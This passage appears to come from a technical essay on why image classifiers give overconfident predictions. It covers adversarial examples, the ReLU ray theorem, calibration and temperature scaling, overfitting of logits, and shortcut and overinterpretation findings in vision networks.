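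The errors were spread unevenly over the classes, with the maxout network labelling 45.3 per cent of its false digits as fives and none as eights. Getting a particular class is harder, but Goodfellow and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 by adding one gradient step to the noise. They succeeded in 75.3 per cent of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7 per cent for aeroplanes to 100 per cent for frogs and trucks. They concluded that Nguyen and colleagues had not needed thousands of generations of evolution in their experiment, except perhaps on ImageNet.

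Only about a third of the values in their noise could occur as pixels in an MNIST image, because about half were below 0 and about one in six were above 1. The test confirms that confidence is high far from the data, but some of that distance comes from values that no image can have.

Linearity might also explain why different networks often give the same label to a meaningless image. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and looked at those that a second classifier also got wrong. Softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function network, which is far less linear, did so 54.3 per cent of the time. That is still well above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis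 does not explain every shared mistake.

### Objections to the linear account

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the number of pixels cancels out. An ordinary logit is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If it also grows in proportion to $n$, a rise of $\varepsilon m n$ is no larger relative to the logit in a large image than in a small one.

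They tested this by training a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens, first on MNIST images of 28 × 28 pixels and then on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, with some noise added to both. The error rate was 2.7 per cent in each case. To make the classifier misclassify 99 per cent of the digits, they had to move the small images a distance of 4.6 and the large ones a distance of 31. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

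Their second test showed that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a linear classifier on images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. Moving a black example towards the other class turned its right half grey and then white, so by the time the classifier changed its answer, a person would have changed theirs too.

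Dimension can still matter. Whether an ordinary logit grows with $n$ depends on how well the weights line up with typical images. If the weights alternate between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, their contributions mostly cancel on a smooth photograph, but a change calculated to match the sign of every weight can shift the logit by the full $\varepsilon m n$. Enlarging a digit does not create this pattern in the weights, so the test with larger images could not detect this effect.

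Tanay and Griffin give a similar explanation. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary without changing its answers on real images, and the tilted boundary may pass very close to those images. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images. A search can still move an image along the direction in which the data hardly vary. They found that the tilt depends on regularisation, the penalties that keep weights small during training, and is worst when these penalties are too weak.

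Tanay and Griffin's objection concerns small changes to normal images, so it does not refute the claim about distant inputs. Their classifier for black and white half-images has no adversarial examples, but it would still give an extreme score to an image if all the values in its right half were ten times the value for white.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how close to linear neural networks are. A network made of ReLUs and ordinary layers is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region into another. They applied it to lines between test images and the versions that the fast gradient sign method produced from them.

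The lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions, so the network was not linear near the image. The regions might still have had similar slopes, in which case a single gradient would be a good guide to the whole path. To check, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. In networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions, so the more robust networks were more linear.

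This rules out the strict version of the linear account, at least for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks measured. But a step along the gradient's signs still fools most networks, so the first gradient must point in a useful direction even if it predicts the size of the change badly. The finding about robust networks also suggests that the function's steepness matters more than its linearity, since a linear function can be almost flat.

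### Why confidence grows along a ray

The piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks leads to an exact result very far from an image, although the same structure counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' account close to the image. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this result for networks that use ReLUs, including those with convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections.

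In each region, such a network computes its logits as $f(x) = Vx + a$, where each class has its own row of weights $v_k$ in the matrix $V$ and its own constant $a_k$. The theorem assumes that no region has a matrix with two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\delta > 0$, however small, there is a class $k$ and a factor $s > 0$ such that

$$p(k \mid s\,x) \geq 1 - \delta$$

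and the confidence tends to one as $s$ goes to infinity. Multiplying every pixel value by a large enough number therefore makes the network as confident as one likes.

The proof follows the ray of points $s\,x$ outwards from the origin. The network has only finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back to it. After some distance the ray must therefore enter a last region and stay there for ever. In that region each logit is

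$$f_k(s\,x) = s\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

which is a straight line in $s$. The class with the steepest line pulls further and further ahead of the others, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability close to one.

Suppose the slopes for dog, cat and teapot in the last region are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the constants are zero. At $s = 10$ the logits are 3, 2 and 0, and the probability of "dog" is 0.71. At $s = 50$ the logits are 15, 10 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.993. At $s = 100$ it is 0.99995. The top probability approaches 1 in this way in every direction except those where two classes tie for the steepest slope, which make up a vanishing share of all directions.

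Hein and colleagues consider the assumption that no two rows are identical very weak. If two rows were identical, their logits would differ by the same amount throughout a region, which the researchers find hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a fixed number, does not avoid the result because it only increases the factor by which the input must be scaled.

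Not every classifier behaves like this. A radial basis function network, or RBF network, compares the input with stored examples $x_l$ and gives each of them less influence the further away it is:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence fades. Far from all the examples, every exponential is almost zero, so all the logits are almost zero and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. For example, suppose there are ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, and the coefficients for any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Then every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is more than 2.7 from the nearest example.

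The RBF network in the theorem is a discriminative classifier trained with the same cross-entropy loss. It also has no estimate of $p(x)$, yet it becomes unsure far from its data. The lack of this estimate therefore cannot explain high confidence by itself, and the form of the function must matter as well.

RBF networks generalise badly, which is why they have not replaced ReLU networks. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a shallow RBF network had an average confidence of 60.6 per cent on normal MNIST digits. When the fast gradient sign method was used to alter the digits, the network misclassified 55.4 per cent of them, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. They also tried deeper RBF networks, but the ones that resisted adversarial changes did not fit even their training data well.

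Hein and colleagues described getting the same behaviour from a neural network as an important open problem. Later solutions change what happens to the logits after the ReLU layers or add a second source of information. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a bell curve of possible values and averages the resulting predictions. Along a ray, the differences between these possible networks grow as fast as the logits, so the average confidence stays below one. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) extends the idea and proves that the probabilities become uniform. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network that estimates whether the input resembles the training data, and the combined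 confidence provably falls with distance. The original theorem therefore covers a single fixed ReLU network with softmax on top, but not every model built from ReLUs.

### Pixels have a limited range

Hein and colleagues stress that the theorem holds only if inputs can grow without limit, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A ray leaves that range after a finite distance, and the theorem does not guarantee high confidence by then. It therefore does not directly explain the images in the previous section, whose pixels all stayed within that range.

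They tested this in practice on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes). They trained a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet on each of the others. For the scaling test, they generated images of random noise and looked for the smallest factor that raised the confidence to 99.9 per cent. They also clipped the scaled values to the range from 0 to 1 so that the results were valid images again.

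| Measurement | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on normal test images | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| Mean confidence on blurred noise | 0.463 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.614 |
| Mean confidence on blurred noise after a gradient search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Median factor to reach 99.9% on random noise | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share above 95% after cutting back to the valid range | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

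The scaling test matched the theorem's prediction in every case, and on MNIST a factor of 1.5 was usually enough. Even networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be unsure about noise eventually reached 99.9 per cent confidence.

The last row is more relevant to real images. With a factor of 8.1, about 88 per cent of the random values exceed 1 and are cut back to 1. This leaves a mostly white image with scattered darker and coloured specks, similar to the white canvases with a few changed pixels that fooled ResNet-50. The classifier was more than 95 per cent confident on nearly all such images. The theorem does not cover them, because cutting values back moves the image off the ray, but they show that regions of very high confidence extend into the valid range.

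The row for blurred noise is less clear-cut. These images stayed within the valid pixel range, and nobody had optimised them. The LeNet's average confidence on them was 46.3 per cent, much lower than the 92.8 per cent that the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues showed on its mistakes. The networks and the noise both differ, so the pixel range may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was still 82.5 per cent. Moving each pixel by at most 0.3 in the direction of higher confidence raised all four networks' confidence to almost 100 per cent.

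Networks can also become less confident on unfamiliar images that nobody has optimised. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on images that differed more and more from their training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches of ImageNet classes. They measured the difference by training a small model to tell the new images from the old ones. The more easily it could do this, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction a network can make without using the image. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards 10 per cent for each.

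"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" traces this drift toward a constant prediction to the network's later layers. Their weights respond mainly to a small set of directions that training images use. Unfamiliar images produce activations that lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants in the network, such as its bias terms. These produce an output close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input.

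The result of Kang and colleagues on shrinking signals is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Kang and colleagues prove their result for inputs whose length is at most one. The networks in their proof are made of ReLUs without constant terms, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. A weak signal therefore delays the rise in confidence along a ray but does not prevent it. Kang and colleagues also report that the drift does not occur for adversarial inputs. Searching for high confidence means looking for the directions to which the later layers respond.

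*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about out-of-distribution images, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Softmax confidence scored between 75 and 99 per cent at telling them from familiar images, depending on the dataset and the network, as long as nobody had designed the images to fool it. Diagrams that show confidence rising in every direction away from the data usually use two-dimensional examples, where distant points easily fall into a confident region. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and many unfamiliar ones get moderate confidence. Very high confidence occurs most reliably in images found by searching for it.

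### What is known about transformers

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply to vision transformers, because they are not piecewise linear. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other when combining information from different patches. They also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a set of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. This turns both 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. If scaling the image only multiplies the activations by a common factor, layer normalisation removes that factor, so the logits do not grow with it.

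Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved this for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, for which one can calculate the average result of training over all random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network, the average output stays below a fixed limit for every input and every training set. Under further conditions, the result extends to a wide class of architectures that can include attention. In small experiments with real networks, the outputs of those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

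A classifier with limited outputs can still be very confident. If one of two logits leads the other by ten, softmax gives it a probability of 99.995 per cent. The limit in the theorem grows with the number of training examples, and Ziomek and colleagues note that it may be far from tight. They also assume training with squared error. Cross-entropy loss can keep falling as the logits grow, so the outputs have no obvious point at which to stop growing. The result makes the mechanism described by Hein and colleagues less likely in transformers, but it does not show that transformers are unsure about strange inputs.

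In *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue that vision transformers tend to be overconfident because attention compares patches in a way that poorly preserves distances between inputs. An input far from the training data may then no longer be far from it in the later layers' representations. They replaced the comparison with one that limits how fast the output can change, and report better calibration and uncertainty estimates on standard benchmarks. These results fit their explanation, but a change that improves calibration on ordinary images doesn't necessarily remove confident regions elsewhere.

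Gupta, Adami and Dolson found direct evidence that such regions exist when their one-pixel search fooled a vision transformer. The model was almost certain of its labels for nearly black squares, even though it is not piecewise linear and every pixel stayed within the valid range.

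## What happens when the training objective itself is pushed too far?

A network's confidence also depends on how long it trains, because larger logits keep lowering the training loss even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The loss on new images may then rise even as the network makes fewer mistakes on them.

### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, the loss on a training image depends only on its margin $m$, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

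$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The network classifies an image correctly when the margin $m$ is positive. The loss falls as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero. If every training image has a positive margin, doubling the weights and constants of the last layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing how any image is classified. Therefore, no finite set of weights minimizes the loss.

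Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed direction and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, if at all. The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. At large margins both the loss and its slope are close to $e^{-m}$, so each step adds an amount proportional to $e^{-m}$ to the margin, and a quantity that grows at the rate $e^{-m}$ grows like $\log t$. With a single example and all constants set to one, the margin would reach 10 after about 22,000 steps and 20 after about 485 million.

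The direction of the weights changes too. Examples close to the boundary have the largest $e^{-m}$, so they soon supply nearly all of the gradient. This slowly turns the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Training can therefore still improve a classifier's answers long after the classifier stops making mistakes on the training data.

The theorem also covers linear classifiers with more than two classes. It covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is being trained and the network's ReLUs no longer switch on or off. It assumes plain gradient descent. When Soudry and colleagues used Adam, a popular variant, training converged to a different boundary.

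### The cost on test images

Suppose a network gets a test image wrong by a margin of 0.5. Its loss on the image is $\log(1 + e^{0.5})$, or about 0.97, and its confidence in the wrong class is 0.62. Multiplying all logits by five raises the loss to 2.58 and the confidence to 0.92 but doesn't change the accuracy.

The same change helps on an image that the network gets right by 0.5, where the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.08. But that reduction of 0.40 is smaller than the increase of 1.60 on the mistake. If a test set consisted entirely of images that the network got right or wrong by 0.5, multiplying the logits by five would raise the average loss whenever more than about one image in five was wrong. With larger factors, the loss on a mistake keeps growing in proportion to the factor, while the loss on a correct answer can't fall below zero.

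Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss of their linear classifiers eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example. They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The second column gives the overall size of the last layer's weights.

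| Epoch | Size of weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell by over a quarter. If nearly all of the final loss came from the misclassified images, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct label.

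Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who only needs the label, but the model has got worse in an important way for someone who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, because its remaining mistakes are harder to tell from its correct answers by their stated probability alone.

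Guo and colleagues had found the same split in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they reduced the size of the training steps at epoch 250, the test loss and test error dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. They conclude that training traded good probabilities for accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Calibration kept improving as they increased this penalty, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation based on growing logits, although they don't claim to have identified causes, and there are probably other causes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression,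 the simplest classifier of this kind, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters, when it cannot memorise the data.

### Measuring calibration and rescaling the logits

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts a network's predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the differences:

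$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95 per cent and gets 51 of them (85 per cent) right. It makes another 40 with an average confidence of 60 per cent and gets 22 (55 per cent) right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

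Guo and colleagues proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$. Engineers choose $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy on images not used in training, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the classes never changes, so the accuracy stays the same. In the test image example, $T = 5$ would exactly undo the multiplication by five.

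On the 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that replaces the single number with a full matrix of weights, overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.49 per cent. The large improvement from a single number suggests that the network's logits were mostly too large by a common factor, as one would expect if training had inflated them.

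### Calibration of newer networks

Guo and colleagues warned in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 networks from 16 families and found that this was no longer a general trend. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated networks. Their advantage in calibration remained after temperature scaling, so it did not come only from a better overall level of confidence.

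Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Longer pretraining (initial training on a large general dataset) had a similar effect. For one large ResNet, it lowered the classification error from 23.2 to 17.6 per cent but raised the calibration error from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent. So pushing the objective further still harmed calibration, but the harm was small compared with the gain in accuracy. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration.

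Comparisons like these depend on how calibration error is measured. Minderer and colleagues show that, after temperature scaling, more accurate ResNets can look either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. Their main conclusions held up when they used other measures.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They are right more often than their confidence suggests. The table compares some of these results with those of Guo's team. The two teams used slightly different bins, so small differences between their figures mean little.

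| Network | Test images | Measured by | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Underconfidence can make a network look robust to distortion. When Hekler and colleagues tested the newer networks on increasingly distorted photographs, accuracy fell, but so did calibration error. They explain that distortion usually makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. Because temperature scaling had corrected EVA's confidence for clear photographs, it raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two most severe of five distortion levels.

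The ImageNet findings did not hold for medical images either. On X-rays, ultrasound scans and two other kinds of image, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, and ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer showed the unusual pattern. Hekler and colleagues suspect that extensive pretraining on similar images explains the behaviour on ImageNet, but they did not test this separately.

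Models that match images with text add a complication because their users choose the classes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) explains that CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, uses a softmax to turn the similarities between an image and the phrases a user lists into probabilities. Minderer's team had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy when they used it this way on ImageNet.

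In a small test on photographs of everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that scaling the scores by a single temperature brought the confidence of OpenCLIP and the newer MetaCLIP 2 closer to their accuracy. SigLIP remained less well calibrated than the other two. It learns a separate yes-or-no score for each pair of image and text, which avoids the forced choice of softmax during training, but this did not give it better probabilities when it had to choose from a fixed list.

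Good calibration is also easy to lose when engineers adapt such a model after training. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text prompt for each new image to lower the entropy of the model's average prediction over altered copies of that image, which concentrates the probability on fewer classes. This objective rewards confidence directly, without any labels to penalise a confident mistake. *A-TPT* (2025) reports that the method improves accuracy but often makes the model overconfident. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) moves CLIP's entropy back towards its level before adaptation, and obtained the lowest average calibration error for each of five adaptation methods tested on four altered versions of ImageNet.

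All of these measurements use the dataset's labels to decide whether an answer is right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods assume one correct label per image, and proposes calibrating to the spread of labels that different people give. For example, on an ImageNet photograph that shows both a desktop computer and a monitor, a network that gives "desktop computer" 95 per cent might be well calibrated to the official labels but far too confident compared with how often people would choose that label.

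### Stopping short of the lowest loss

Label smoothing gives the loss a minimum at finite logits. The usual targets are a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the correct class has a target of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and every other class has $\varepsilon/K$. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94. Increasing the margin further raises the loss. With a thousand classes and the same $\varepsilon$, the best margin is about 9.1.

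Label smoothing limits confidence during training, but by the same amount for easy and difficult images. Minderer's team trained networks with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on distorted ImageNet photographs. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest calibration error, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how severe the distortion was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing did best at every level of distortion. The team therefore recommends training without label smoothing and rescaling the logits afterwards. The one clearly underconfident model family in their study was also the only one trained with label smoothing, so smoothing may have contributed to the underconfidence that Hekler's team later measured.

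Early stopping keeps the targets unchanged and ends training before the logits grow too large. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that it can be essential when labels are partly random. If 80 per cent of pictures of a certain kind are labelled "dog" and the rest "wolf", the right margin for "dog" is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. But a model with more parameters than training examples can fit every label, including the "wolf" labels, and training then pushes all the margins towards infinity.

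In this setting, gradient descent stopped at the right time approaches the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. If it runs to the end, its expected loss on new data is unbounded and its calibration error persists. Accuracy can also suffer. For a broad class of such problems, a model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to approach the lowest possible error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters, both the loss and the error rate on new data rose once the model fitted all its training labels.

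That is worse than what happened on CIFAR-10, where the error kept falling. This is partly because the theorem of Wu and colleagues assumes that a constant share of labels is unpredictable, whereas most CIFAR-10 pictures have an obvious right answer. Their theorem is also about linear models, and the ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

Engineers have to use validation images to decide when to stop training, and they usually stop when the validation loss is lowest. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show that this is a compromise between reducing two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the finished probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the part that would remain, and it measures how poorly the network's outputs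 separate the classes. Calibration error here is measured in units of loss, so it is not the same number as the ECE.

When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts of the loss reached their lowest values at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss was the best for neither. They therefore recommend applying temperature scaling after every epoch, keeping the network with the lowest loss after scaling, and using its scaled probabilities. This gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data. The two readings of a rising validation loss are compatible, because part of the rise may come from logits that are too large, which can be corrected afterwards, and part from a real loss of the ability to tell the classes apart.

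### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

Overfitting follows the pattern of Goodhart's law, and training relies on two proxies. Cross-entropy is a proxy for accuracy, which gradient descent can't use directly because a tiny change to the weights usually changes none of the network's answers. The training photographs are a proxy for all the images the network will meet. At first, lowering the training loss also improves results on new images, but in the most severe cases those results later get worse while the training loss keeps falling.

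Whether the training objective has been pushed too far depends on which result one cares about. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the probabilities got worse but the predicted labels became more accurate, so only someone who needs good probabilities would call it over-optimisation. In the simulation with random labels, both got worse. When the logits are simply too large, the damage is unusually easy to repair, because dividing them all by one number restores sensible probabilities without retraining.

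### Good calibration on photographs, high confidence on static

The expected calibration error is an average over a set of test images. Adding one meaningless image with 100 per cent confidence to a set of 50,000 would change the error by only about 0.002 percentage points. A network can therefore have excellent calibration on the test set and still assign 100 per cent confidence to any number of images outside it.

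Minderer's team hopes that good calibration on ordinary and moderately altered images will generally carry over to unanticipated changes. Their evidence comes from photographs that are new, distorted, or unusually difficult, and from drawings or sculptures of ImageNet classes. Each of these images shows an object with a correct label, so the network can classify it correctly, which is impossible with static.

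The ViT-B/16 in the table was fairly well calibrated on ImageNet photographs, yet the one-pixel search fooled a network of the same design with nearly black squares. Temperature scaling would change the confidence on those squares but leave the same class ranked first. Halving the logits, for example, would reduce a lead of ten over a single rival to five, which still gives 99.3 per cent confidence, and the search could continue from there.

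## What has the classifier learned to respond to, if not the object?

A network can lower its cross-entropy loss by using any pattern that goes with the label in the training photographs, even one that isn't part of the object. If most photographs of cows show grass, for example, green ground is evidence for "cow". The learned proxy is therefore whatever separates the classes in the dataset, which researchers have found includes backgrounds, surface textures, scattered pixels and patterns too faint for people to see. A search for a high score only has to reproduce some of these, and they need not form an object.

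### Shortcut features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps a network do well on test images from the same source as its training images, but fails on images that differ systematically from them. Ordinary validation catches overfitting but misses shortcuts, because the validation images also come from that source.

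In one simple example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in those pictures showed that the network was supposed to use shape.

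The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. Networks trained mostly on images of cows on grass similarly do badly on cows on a beach. Larger datasets don't reliably help, because the cows in them are mostly on grass too.

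Texture is a less obvious shortcut, since it does belong to the object. Geirhos and colleagues summarise a 2019 experiment that set texture against shape. One picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and standard networks classify it as an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. They attribute this to discriminative training, which uses any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart and never requires the network to learn how an object's features fit together. One would expect such a network to give a high score to the evolved "baseball", which was little more than red stitching on white.

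### Confident answers from five per cent of the pixels

People can at least recognise grass and elephant skin. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks can also classify photographs from a few scattered pixels in which people see nothing. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no recognisable content.

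To find these pixels, they looked for a set $S$ that is as small as possible while still satisfying

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's confidence in the class $c$ that it predicted for the whole image, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search works backwards from the whole image:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and note how far the confidence falls.
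2. Permanently mask the pixel that made the least difference.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.

The network's answer depends most on the pixels that remain longest. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the procedure takes about half a million runs of the network. An ImageNet image would need over a billion, so Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank the pixels and masked many at a time.

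On CIFAR-10, the average image needed less than 5 per cent of its pixels, or about 51, to keep the network at least 99 per cent confident. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5 per cent of every image's pixels and compared these selected pixels with a random 5 per cent. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the last two columns, they trained new networks only on masked images and tested them on images masked the same way.

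| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks were almost as accurate when they saw only the selected 5 per cent of an image's pixels, with the rest masked. Their average confidence rose by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

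Carter and colleagues trained the new networks to rule out the possibility that the original ones were simply overconfident about strange input, as they are about static. A network that has only seen 51 pixels per image can't classify new images correctly unless those pixels carry information about the label. The researchers conclude that the patterns are "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark", which a network can use to classify unseen images correctly. They compare this to a skin cancer classifier that had learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler next to a lesion they already find suspicious, so the ruler does predict cancer in the dataset, and no test on the same dataset would reveal the problem.

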